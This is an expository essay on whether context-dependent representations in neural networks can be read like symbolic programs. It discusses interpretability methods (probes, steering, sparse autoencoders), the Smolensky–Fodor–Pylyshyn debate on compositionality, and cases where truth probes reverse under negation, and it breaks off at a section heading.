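# Why Context-Dependent Neural Representations Cannot Be Read Like Symbolic Programs, and What Can Still Be Understood

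## Reading a program and reading a neural network

A neural network is a computing system that gains its abilities through training. Engineers design the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the network does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have hundreds of billions of parameters. No programmer writes the methods a trained model uses. In almost all cases, developers do not understand these methods either, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

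Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. Much of the hope rests on an analogy with ordinary software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily read. Olah also compared the numbers the network computes as it runs to the contents of the computer's memory. The analogy gives hope because engineers do reverse engineer compiled programs, even very large ones.

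Philosophers and cognitive scientists have disputed one part of this analogy since 1988. A program consists of symbols, discrete tokens that keep the same form and meaning wherever they occur within their scope. A neural network instead represents a thing with a pattern across many numbers, and that pattern often varies with its context, that is, the surrounding input and the rest of the network's state. A rule for interpreting the pattern may therefore work in one context and fail in another.

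### A program that reverses a list

The following program, in the language Python, reverses a list of three letters.

```
result = []
for item in ["Q", "M", "Z"]:
    result = [item] + result
print(result)
```

Line 1 creates an empty list named `result`. Line 2 takes the letters one at a time, names each one `item`, and runs line 3. Line 3 builds a new list, with the current letter followed by the old `result`, and moves the name `result` to the new list. Line 4 prints the outcome.

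| Pass through line 3 | `item` | `result` before | `result` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | (empty) | Q |
| 2 | M | Q | M Q |
| 3 | Z | M Q | Z M Q |

The value of `result` changes three times, but after every pass it holds the letters taken so far, in reverse order. A reader who sees this no longer needs the trace. The description is true of the empty list at the start, and each pass keeps it true, so it is still true when the letters run out. This argument covers lists of any length, so nobody has to test the roughly 141 trillion ten-letter lists over the English alphabet. Olah's explanation for why reading code works is that the description of what the code does doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the input, even though the number of possible inputs does.

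The argument depends on several properties of the program, and the rules of the language guarantee the one that concerns names. Under the Python documentation's *Execution model*, each occurrence of a name refers to a particular binding, which attaches the name to an object. The nearest enclosing scope, the region of the program in which a name is visible, determines which binding. Another function could use `result` for a tax refund without confusion, because a reader can tell from the text which `result` a line refers to.

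To interpret a variable, we need to know its name, its value and how far the program has run. Dijkstra made this point in 1968 in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, using the example of a variable n that counts the people entering an empty room. Between the moment someone walks in and the moment the program increases n, its value is one less than the number of people present. The reversal program has a similar lag at the start of the second pass, when `item` is already M but `result` still holds only Q.

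So programs are context-dependent too. This does little harm in a well-written program, because two coordinates, the line about to run and the number of the current pass through a loop, show how far the process has got. Dijkstra objected to the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump to another line, because its unrestrained use makes it very hard to find helpful coordinates. A count of every action since the program started would still identify each moment uniquely, but it would be useless for working out when n is one short.

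Each step also depends on few others. Line 3 uses only `item` and `result`, so a reader can check it without looking at the rest of the program. Programmers can easily lose this property. If line 3 changed the old list in place instead of building a new one, the value of any other name attached to that list would also change, and a reader checking line 3 would have to consider every such name.

The meaning of line 3 comes from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Philosophers of language call this compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the general principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. For example, changing `[item] + result` to `result + [item]` keeps the same parts but makes the program copy the list instead of reversing it. Designers of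 artificial languages, including programming languages, often shape the grammar to match the meanings.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on earlier conversation or on what the speaker has in mind. Words such as "I" make English hard to fit to this rule. Caesar and Cicero can both say "I conquered Gaul", but the sentence is true only when Caesar says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes an expression's standing meaning, which convention fixes for all speakers, from its occasion meaning, which depends partly on the setting. The word `item` in the program behaves rather like "I", since it always means the current letter, but which letter that is depends on the pass.

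Finally, the states of the program are discrete. The value of `item` is Q, M or Z, never something in between. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described digital computers as machines that move by "sudden jumps or clicks" from one definite state to another. He conceded that strictly speaking no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, has positions between on and off, but for most purposes people can ignore them. Treating computers as discrete is useful because small errors in such machines do not grow, so reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it many steps later.

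### The same list in a language model

Suppose someone types "Reverse this list: Q M Z" into a language model. The model is almost certainly a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. If M is its own token, it enters the model with the same vector whatever letters surround it, leaving aside information about its position.

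The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position of the input is an activation vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule by which a layer updates it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the activation vector for token number $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the attention component, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the components have added up to that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this description as an approximation because it leaves out some rescaling between the steps. A later addition can cancel an earlier one. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Mechanistic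 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory where different parts of the model can store and retrieve information.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. For each position, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at the positions available to it, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. For example, a head might help produce the correct first letter of the answer by putting most of its weight on the position of Z and copying information about that letter to the end of the text. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time and adds content that it computes from the vector there.

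The vector at M begins as a vector for the letter M alone, but after one layer it may also carry information about the Q before it and the instruction to reverse. The Z after it has no effect on it, because models of this kind process text from left to right.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. If Z has the highest probability, the software appends it to the text and repeats the procedure to produce M and then Q.

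A researcher who has the parameters can record every number in this process. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares such a record to a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode for every neuron. Researchers can also change the numbers during a run, for example by copying in an activation from another run, a technique called activation patching. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) applies it to the sentences "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", each followed by a prompt that asks, in effect, who will see the student. If inserting an activation from the linguist run into the actor run moves the answer towards "linguist", that activation matters for the answer.

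These numbers do not amount to an explanation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by printing a sentence's grammatical tree next to a vector for it, which begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and continues for about fifty entries. A full log of the activations for Q M Z shows what the network did on that input, but a reader cannot tell from it, without running the model again, how the model would treat a list of nine letters or at what length it would start to make mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard, by which someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it.

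The log has no equivalent of variable names. Olah remarks that a statement such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` are. Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program also has no names, and must divide the memory into variables that make sense separately, then work out what each one represents. Olah holds that mechanistic interpretability is possible only if activations can likewise be broken into pieces that people can understand independently.

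The transformer architecture does not prevent a network from being read like a program. *Tracr* (2023) presents transformers compiled from short, readable programs, so the meaning of each part was known from the start. A trained model does not come with these meanings. Individual neurons, roughly the single entries in a layer's list of numbers, are the obvious units to try to interpret, but researchers found early on that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

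### Directions, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Most current work therefore looks for directions in the space of activation vectors. A direction can involve many neurons at once, and researchers often take each direction to stand for one concept. In a toy example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the network encodes "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. If real networks work this way, a researcher who knows a concept's direction can estimate from any activation vector how strongly the concept is present.

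A probe is a simple decoder, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples. To find out whether a model represents the second letter in a list, they can collect activation vectors $h$ from thousands of lists and fit numbers $W$ and $b$ so that $Wh + b$ gives the right letter the highest score. If the probe also works on new lists, the information is present in the activations and easy to extract. Sharkey and colleagues caution, however, that probes detect correlations, so the model may not use that information.

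Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Unlike probing, it provides causal evidence. If adding more of a direction produces more of the matching behaviour, the direction influences the output. McCoy and colleagues describe a case in which researchers amplified a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model kept mentioning the bridge.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a concept beforehand, although it relies on its own assumptions about how networks store concepts. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. People or other models then label the entries based on the texts that activate them, producing a list of candidate concepts. Zhang and McCoy note that the entries often make sense and that researchers still debate how well the method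 works.

### The question

Each of these tools relies on some link between vectors and meanings. A decoder is a rule that assigns a meaning to an activation vector, and a fixed decoder is one that researchers apply in the same way in every context. Trained probes and the labels on dictionary entries are both fixed decoders.

Anyone with a network's parameters and enough hardware can inspect and repeat every step of its computation, but it is unclear whether those steps can have stable meanings. To read a network as one reads the reversal program, a researcher would have to divide its activations into parts, find a decoder for each part that remains correct across all the inputs of interest, and show that later layers use each part in keeping with the meaning its decoder assigns. Whether this is possible may differ from one part of a network to another, and may depend on how wide a range of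 inputs the researcher considers.

A decoder can depend on context and still be useful. The word "I" refers to a different person for each speaker, and the variable n in Dijkstra's example is sometimes one less than the true count. In both cases a short rule connects the context to the meaning, so a reader who knows the rule loses very little. A decoder that needed the network's entire state to interpret any one part would be like Dijkstra's count of every action since the program started, which is exact at each moment but doesn't help the reader.

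## Representations whose parts change with context: the argument since 1988

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether the mind works like a program. The traditional view was that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as the list-reversal program operates on `item` and `result`. Connectionists modelled thinking with neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers along weighted connections. Both sides wanted a theory of the human mind, but to argue about it they had to work out what the parts of a network's representation are and whether those parts keep their meaning. Anyone who wants to read a network has to answer the same questions.

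Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a single unit usually doesn't represent anything ordinary language has a word for. A concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky called the activities of individual units subsymbols because together they make up what a traditional model would treat as one symbol.

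### Coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree

In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the traditional view, suggested finding the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of "cup without coffee" from that of "cup with coffee". Smolensky tried this on an imagined network whose units stand for features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the handle, because the empty cup has one too. The remaining pattern represents coffee only as it occurs in a cup, because it still includes contact with porcelain.

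The choice of a cup was arbitrary. Smolensky pointed out that the same subtraction with "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee" would give quite different results. He did not list the features for these cases, so the table below is an invented illustration. It assumes that the can holds roasted beans, the tree's coffee is still inside the berries, and the man is holding a hot cup of coffee. A 1 means the feature is active. The last four columns show what remains after each subtraction.

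| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee (cup) | Coffee (can) | Coffee (tree) | Coffee (man) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard beans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beans touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
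| Red berries on a branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fingers around something warm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A man without coffee has no cup in his hand, so subtracting him from a man with coffee leaves the cup as well as the coffee. The cup's handle therefore counts as part of the coffee in the man's column.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how far two patterns overlap. For patterns of this kind it is 0 when they have no active feature in common and 1 when they are identical. The cup and can patterns have three active features each and share only the burnt smell, so their similarity is

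$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}\times\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

The cup and man patterns are much closer, with a similarity of 3/(√3 × √5), or about 0.77. The cup and tree patterns have a similarity of 0, although both overlap with the can pattern. No feature is active in all four columns.

Smolensky compared this mixture of similarities and differences to a family resemblance. He thought that because the patterns overlap, the units in a network that receive them respond in similar ways, which serves nearly the same purpose as having exactly the same symbol each time. With the invented numbers, that is plausible for the cup and the man but not for the cup and the tree.

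Smolensky named two differences between such a pattern and the phrase "cup with coffee". First, the phrase divides cleanly into three words, while the pattern divides only approximately, because a feature such as brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to the combination of cup and coffee rather than to either one. Second, the pattern for coffee is a context-dependent constituent, a part whose make-up varies with the whole it belongs to. The word "coffee" has the same six letters after "cup with" and after "tree with", and its context is the words around it. In the network, the context is inside the pattern for coffee, among the subsymbols that compose it.

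A fixed decoder can easily misread patterns like these. Suppose a researcher knows only the cup pattern and decides that coffee is present when at least two of its three features are active. This rule works for the man but misses the can and the tree. Lowering the threshold to one feature detects the can, but also wrongly identifies burnt toast as coffee.

A researcher who has seen all four cases can do better with a rule that gives one point for hot liquid, one for a burnt smell and two for hard beans, and counts a total of two or more as coffee. This rule gives the right answer for the cup, the can, the tree and the man, and it correctly excludes the empty cup, burnt toast and hot milk. The rule is a fixed decoder, in effect a tiny probe, so a pattern can vary with context and still have a fixed decoder that works across many contexts. But the rule can fail on a case nobody included, such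 as a can of dried kidney beans, which scores two points and is wrongly counted as coffee.

Smolensky's example is a thought experiment with features chosen because they are easy to describe, and he remarked that the real ones should be finer. It illustrates what context-dependence would look like, but whether trained networks store concepts this way is an empirical question.

### Exact and approximate descriptions

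Smolensky connected the coffee example to a broader claim about levels of description. A description at the conceptual level uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, such as coffee, voltage or the past tense. A description at the subconceptual level uses the activities of units and the strengths of connections. A symbolic model's program describes it exactly at the conceptual level, so a reader can predict what the model will do without knowing how the computer implements it. For example, a reader of the list-reversal program does not need to know how the computer stores a list.

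Smolensky held that only the subconceptual description of a network is exact. A conceptual description can be a good approximation when the network follows explicit rules one after another, as a beginner does with memorised instructions. It is only a rough approximation of intuitive processing, by which he meant almost all skilled performance, including perception and fluent speech. A conceptual account of such processing will leave things out, use loose qualitative terms, or hold only under idealised conditions.

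Smolensky compared network models to quantum mechanics and symbolic models to classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is accurate enough for a thrown ball but fails for an electron in an atom, and quantum mechanics explains both facts. Similarly, he wanted a theory of networks to explain where and why symbolic descriptions are valid, rather than replace them.

A small network that he built with Mary Riley illustrates the idea. It answers questions about one electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if someone increases a resistance. Many of its units each encode one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, and the network settles into the state that best fits these combinations. No part of it contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. Yet given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always reaches the correct answer, so one can correctly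 predict its answers by assuming that it applies Ohm's law. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the constraints as it can and may violate Ohm's law, which tests using only well-posed questions would not reveal.

Concept-level accounts become inexact partly because of nonlinearity. In a purely linear network, every unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs. If $W$ stands for the weights, then

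$$W(\text{cup} + \text{coffee}) = W(\text{cup}) + W(\text{coffee})$$

A researcher can therefore follow cup and coffee through such a network separately and add the results at the end. Smolensky notes that in this case the same kind of law holds for concepts as for units. Suppose we add a unit that becomes active only when its total input exceeds 1.5, and that cup and coffee each contribute 1. The unit is active when both are present and inactive when only one is, so its response cannot be split into a part due to cup and a part due to coffee. Linear networks can compute only a limited range of things, so nearly all networks of interest contain nonlinear units. Smolensky pointed out, however, that most such units combine their inputs linearly before the nonlinear step, so he expected concept-level laws to hold approximately.

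### The demand for parts that stay the same

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that minds need the kind of part that the coffee example lacks. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. People who learned a language by memorising a phrase book would lack it, because they could learn one page without the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers have it because the two sentences consist of the same words, and each word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs".

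Words usually keep the same meaning from one sentence to another, but idioms are an exception. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does not tell a reader that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are as systematic as sentences, so mental representations must also consist of reusable parts with stable meanings. They concluded that a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a symbolic system, as a computer chip runs a program.

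They read the coffee passage as a denial that representations are compositional, which would make language in general work like the idiom "kick the bucket". They answered the idea of a family resemblance with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows because "slower than" picks out the same relation each time. If it picked out two relations that were merely similar, someone would have to say what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. It is not enough for both relations to be transitive, meaning that if the relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" do not imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

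This objection matters for reading a network as well as for theories of mind. The argument that the list-reversal program works depends on a description of `result` that stays true after every pass. Suppose a similar description of a network had a 99 per cent chance of being right at each step, with independent errors. The chance that it was right at all of the first 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A description that is almost always right at any one step can therefore be a poor guide to a long computation.

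However, the objection applies to meanings that vary, while the coffee example is mainly about forms that vary. In joined-up handwriting, the shape of an "o" depends on the letters next to it, but it is still an "o". The four coffee patterns could also differ in form and all mean coffee, provided that the rest of the network treated them alike. In that case, the inference about turtles is safe, and reading the network requires a decoder that recognizes all four patterns as coffee. If the meaning itself changes with context, no decoder that reports a single meaning will be correct. Smolensky's wording leaves both readings open, because he says that the cup pattern represents coffee "in some sense", but coffee in the context of a cup.

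Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for some dependence on context. For example, a good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves a person refreshed. They proposed that "good" has one meaning, roughly "answers to the relevant interest in", with a gap that the noun fills. The case of "I" is similar. Their demand for stable contributions is therefore compatible with parts that vary, as long as the rule behind the variation is stable.

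### Structure without fixed parts

Smolensky answered the demand with the tensor product representation, a method for building structured vectors that *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* defines for pairs of variables and values. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected it in 1990. Their reply depends on a definition, quoted by Aydede in *Language of Thought*, under which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is "tokened" (an actual instance of it is produced) whenever the second is. Line 3 of the reversal program has `item` as a classical constituent, because nobody can write the line without writing `item`. The pattern for "cup with coffee" has no such constituent for coffee, because no single coffee pattern occurs in every phrase about coffee.

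Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that if a representation does not literally contain its parts, those parts can have no effects. No process could then respond to them, and nothing would explain how the network could treat "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" as related. Aydede found that they supported this inference with little more than the question of how else it could work, and judged the matter empirical and still open.

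Results from one experiment count against the step. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a network that turned active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object could each be one of five words, which gives 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Each word was a list of 13 numbers. An encoder network compressed three such lists into one list of the same length, and repeated this compression for phrases inside a sentence. Every sentence thus became a single vector of 13 numbers, with no separate part reserved for "John". A matching decoder recovered the words.

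Chalmers then trained a second network to convert the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive counterpart. After training on 75 pairs, it correctly converted all 50 of the remaining active sentences. Conversion from passive to active worked equally well. The network used information about sentence structure that was spread across the vector, without decoding the sentence into words, rearranging them and encoding them again.

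The experiment has clear limits. The language was tiny, the second network saw 60 per cent of the pairs during training, and the encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. Chalmers also said that the learning was unrealistic as a model of people. But Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that structure of this kind could not have effects, and a small counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

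Chalmers used the experiment to support a broader criticism of Fodor and Pylyshyn, that they had reasoned mainly about networks with one unit per concept. In such a network each concept has a fixed place, and concepts can be combined only by switching on their units together, so "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are indistinguishable. Classical systems avoid this because they can move a symbol from one place to another. Distributed representations can be movable too, either by occupying different units at different times or by taking different forms over the same units. A network can therefore represent John as the lover with one pattern and John as the beloved with another.

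On this account, variation with context makes structure possible in a network. It also means that no single pattern always and only stands for John, which makes it hard to read the network with a fixed decoder. In answering Fodor and Pylyshyn, Chalmers gave up the fixed patterns that would have made their kind of part easy to find.

Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning proves too much. They meant to exempt networks that implement symbolic systems, but nothing in their argument against distributed representations exempts such networks. As stated, the argument implies that no network could have compositional representations, even one built to run a symbolic program, but both sides agreed that networks of that kind are possible.

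Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a theory must explain why thought has to be systematic, since they considered its systematicity a law of nature. They granted for the sake of argument that someone could wire a network to represent "John loves the girl" if and only if it represents "the girl loves John", but argued that someone could as easily wire it to pair the first sentence with *The Last of the Mohicans*. Chalmers replied that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that the relevant test is whether systematicity emerges reliably as a mind develops. He conceded that connectionists could not yet explain how development would do this.

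Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argued that symbolic systems have no advantage here. A system that can produce the symbols for John, loving and the girl can rearrange them only if it also has suitable algorithms, and classicists simply assume it has. Connectionists may then assume suitable weights. Anyone studying a particular trained model can set this part of the dispute aside, because they can test whether the network treats "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" alike without knowing whether it had to.

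The philosophers did not reach agreement. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, maintained that connectionists had to explain systematicity to offer an adequate alternative. Aydede argued that part of the dispute was about labels. He counted a network as having a language of thought if its representations combine systematically and its operations respond to their structure, whether or not the parts are literally present in the whole. In this sense, a system could be symbolic without containing anything a researcher could identify as a symbol.

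### The argument against reading networks like programs

Put together, the two sides of the exchange supply an argument about interpretability.

1. To read a system like a program, a person must be able to divide its states into parts whose meanings are stable, or vary only by a rule short enough to use.
2. Under any usable decoder, the representations in neural networks do not have such parts.
3. Reinterpreting the representations cannot supply such parts, because a decoder complicated enough to find stable meanings everywhere would have to do the network's work itself.

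Therefore, nobody can read neural networks like programs.

Premise 1 applies Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand to the person who reads a system instead of to the system, and sets a standard that real programs may not always meet. Premise 2 generalises Smolensky's context-dependent constituents, but goes further than he did, because he expected concept-level descriptions to be approximate, and approximate descriptions can be usable. The word "usable" is also necessary in the premise because some decoder nearly always exists. If a network gives different vectors to different inputs, a long enough table can assign the right meaning to each vector, but the table would not help with an input that is not on it.

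Premise 3 rules out crediting a network with a computation that the decoder performs. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a language model has already reversed the list Q M Z at its third layer. The vectors there still carry information about the three letters and their order. The researcher trains a powerful decoder on them, and it outputs Z M Q. If the decoder learned to reverse lists by itself, it would give this answer even if the model had only stored its input at the third layer. Making the premise precise would require saying how much work a decoder may do before its output stops being a reading of the network.

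Chalmers's experiment tests premises 2 and 3. The encoding varies with context, but one decoder recovers the words of every sentence. That decoder cannot be what turns active sentences into passive ones, because Chalmers trained it to recover words before the conversion network had learned anything. So at this very small scale, both premises fail for the vectors that enter and leave the conversion network. They may still hold for what happens inside it, where the conversion passes through 13 hidden units. In a program that did the same job, a reader could find the step that moves John from the front of the sentence to the back, but Chalmers describes the network's conversion as direct and holistic, with no such step.

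The argument is about whether a network's parts keep their meaning, which is a separate problem from the network's size. Smolensky raised the problem of size too, when he compared studying a network to asking a physicist for the paths of 20 particles in a gas of 10,000, each with its own mass, and with 500,000 different forces between them. Faster computers and more researchers would help with that problem. They would also help with a payroll system of ten million lines, because each line can be checked against names that keep their meaning, and a hundred people can divide the lines between them. If premises 2 and 3 are true, researchers cannot divide up even a small network in this way. If a network with a trillion parameters had stable parts, its size would make reading it slow but not impossible.

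Walid Saba defends the strong conclusion in an article on explainable AI in Communications of the ACM. Saba argues that explanation requires semantics, that semantics requires reversible composition, and that networks compose their features irreversibly, so nobody can explain what they do. The article discusses a proposal to explain an image label by reporting that neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that the label would have been "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Saba objects that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce 0.87. For example, if a neuron has two inputs of 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.37, or 0.6 and 0.27.

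This version of the argument is weaker than the one above. A trained network's weights are fixed and a researcher can record its inputs on any run, so the researcher can tell which of those combinations occurred. Similarly, the sum 7 might have come from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, but anyone who has the program and a trace of its run can see which. Saba also attributes the requirement of reversibility to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but their principle of compositionality was about stable contributions to meaning. Saba says that nobody has ever answered their criticism, although Smolensky and Chalmers both replied to it.

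Even with a complete record, the researcher still has to find out what the inputs mean, which gives some support to Saba's point about decomposition. The vector for "dogs jump" in the earlier toy example is the sum of infinitely many pairs of vectors. The researcher can split it in only one way if "dogs" and "jump" each have a fixed direction that is already known. If the direction for "dogs" changed when it was combined with "jump", as the direction for "coffee" changes between the contexts of a cup and a tree, a dictionary with one fixed entry for "dogs" would give the wrong split.

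## What a fixed dictionary of internal features assumes

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder usually give each entry in its dictionary one label. If they find an entry for dogs, they expect it to stand for dogs in a children's story, a veterinary bill and a weather report about "raining cats and dogs". They can rely on the label only if the entry keeps the same meaning when the context changes.

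Sometimes the vector changes from one prompt to the next, but the rule for reading it stays the same. In the list-reversal prompt, a probe for the current letter may still work after the vector at M has picked up information about the Q before it, because the new information lies along other directions.

In other cases, the rule for reading the vectors changes with context. A probe that reports the right letter in one context may report the wrong one in another, even though the model still represents the right letter. Only these cases are a problem for a fixed decoder. Because "context-dependent" describes both kinds of case, readers can easily mistake evidence that vectors vary for evidence that no single rule can read them.

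### The smallest code that defeats a probe

Suppose a network has to track whether a statement is true. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 or −1 depending on the context, such as whether the statement appears in a news report or in a list of common myths. The network stores s and the product y = t × s, but not t itself.

A researcher collects examples from news reports, where s is always +1, and trains a probe on y. The probe learns that a positive y means "true".

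| Statement | t | s | y = t × s | Probe's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the news | +1 | +1 | +1 | true | yes |
| False, in the news | −1 | +1 | −1 | false | yes |
| True, in the myth list | +1 | −1 | −1 | false | no |
| False, in the myth list | −1 | −1 | +1 | true | no |

The probe scores 100 per cent on news reports and 0 per cent on the myth list. Training it on both kinds of text would not help, because y is positive for one true statement and one false one.

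Giving the probe both y and s helps only a little. A linear probe computes a score ay + bs + c and outputs "true" when the score is positive. The scores for the two true statements, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c. The scores for the two false ones, −a + b + c and a − b + c, also add up to 2c. To get all four right, the first total would have to be positive and the second zero or negative, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four right, for example by outputting "true" only when y and s are both +1.

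A decoder that can multiply gets all four right, because y × s = t × s² = t. It applies the same rule everywhere, so it is a fixed decoder by the definition used so far. Whether a code is fixed therefore depends on which decoders the researcher allows. But a vector with 2,304 entries has about 2.7 million pairs of entries to multiply, and a decoder that can use so many products may compute the answer itself.

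*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a test that neuroscientists use for this kind of failure. Researchers usually test a decoder on trials held back from every experimental condition. In this stricter test, they train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others. If all the data came from news reports, the probe for t would pass the usual test, but it would fail the stricter one.

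A decoder that scores well below chance has picked up the right information but assigns the labels the wrong way round. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* gives an example from people chasing prey in an on-screen game. A classifier trained on brain activity to tell whether the player was on the left or the right scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the player had chosen and 0.32 for the other prey, where chance is 0.5. Learning can also produce a decoder that transfers. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys' neurons responded to a task's context in a way that carried over to a second set of stimuli only after training.

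### A truth probe that reverses on "not"

Language models contain similar codes. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied how a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, represents the truth of simple statements. A direction fitted to affirmative statements ranked a randomly chosen true one above a randomly chosen false one with probability 0.981. For negated statements, such as "The Sun is not a planet", the probability was 0.079, so the same direction nearly always ranked the false statement higher.

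However, another direction, fitted to both kinds of statement, scored 0.954 on the negated ones. A small change to the example explains how both results can hold. Let s be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and suppose the network stores t in one entry and r × t × s in another, where r is a fixed number. The difference between true and false affirmative statements then points along (1, r). A true negated statement has the vector (1, −r), and its score along that direction is

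$$1 \times 1 + r \times (-r) = 1 - r^2$$

If r is less than 1, the score is positive and the affirmative probe still works. If r is 1, the two parts cancel and the probe is useless. If r is greater than 1, the probe's answers reverse. In all three cases, a probe that reads only the first entry is right every time. The angle Vicidomini measured between the affirmative and negated truth directions corresponds to an r of about 1.56.

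So the reversal came from training on too narrow a range of statements, and a fixed linear decoder did exist. Vicidomini credits the basic finding to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who reported in 2024 that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They also reported that truth occupies a two-dimensional space instead of a single line.

How often this happens depends on how many such products a model stores, and how strongly. Contributors to the LessWrong forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* debated evidence that linear probes can recover combinations like t × s even for features with no obvious connection. (An XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true, and t × s carries the same information.) If models stored all such combinations as strongly as the features themselves, r would be 1, and a probe would fail whenever any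 feature that was constant in its training data changed. One contributor replied that probes don't fail nearly that often, probably because models represent basic features more strongly than combinations of them, which corresponds to an r below 1.

The evidence for the combinations is also easy to overrate. One contributor tried to repeat the result on another model and reached at most 75 per cent accuracy on the combination, against more than 90 per cent on the separate features. Another pointed out that a probe can reach about 75 per cent just by detecting whether either feature is present, the same three out of four that a linear rule gets on y and s.

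### Neurons with several meanings

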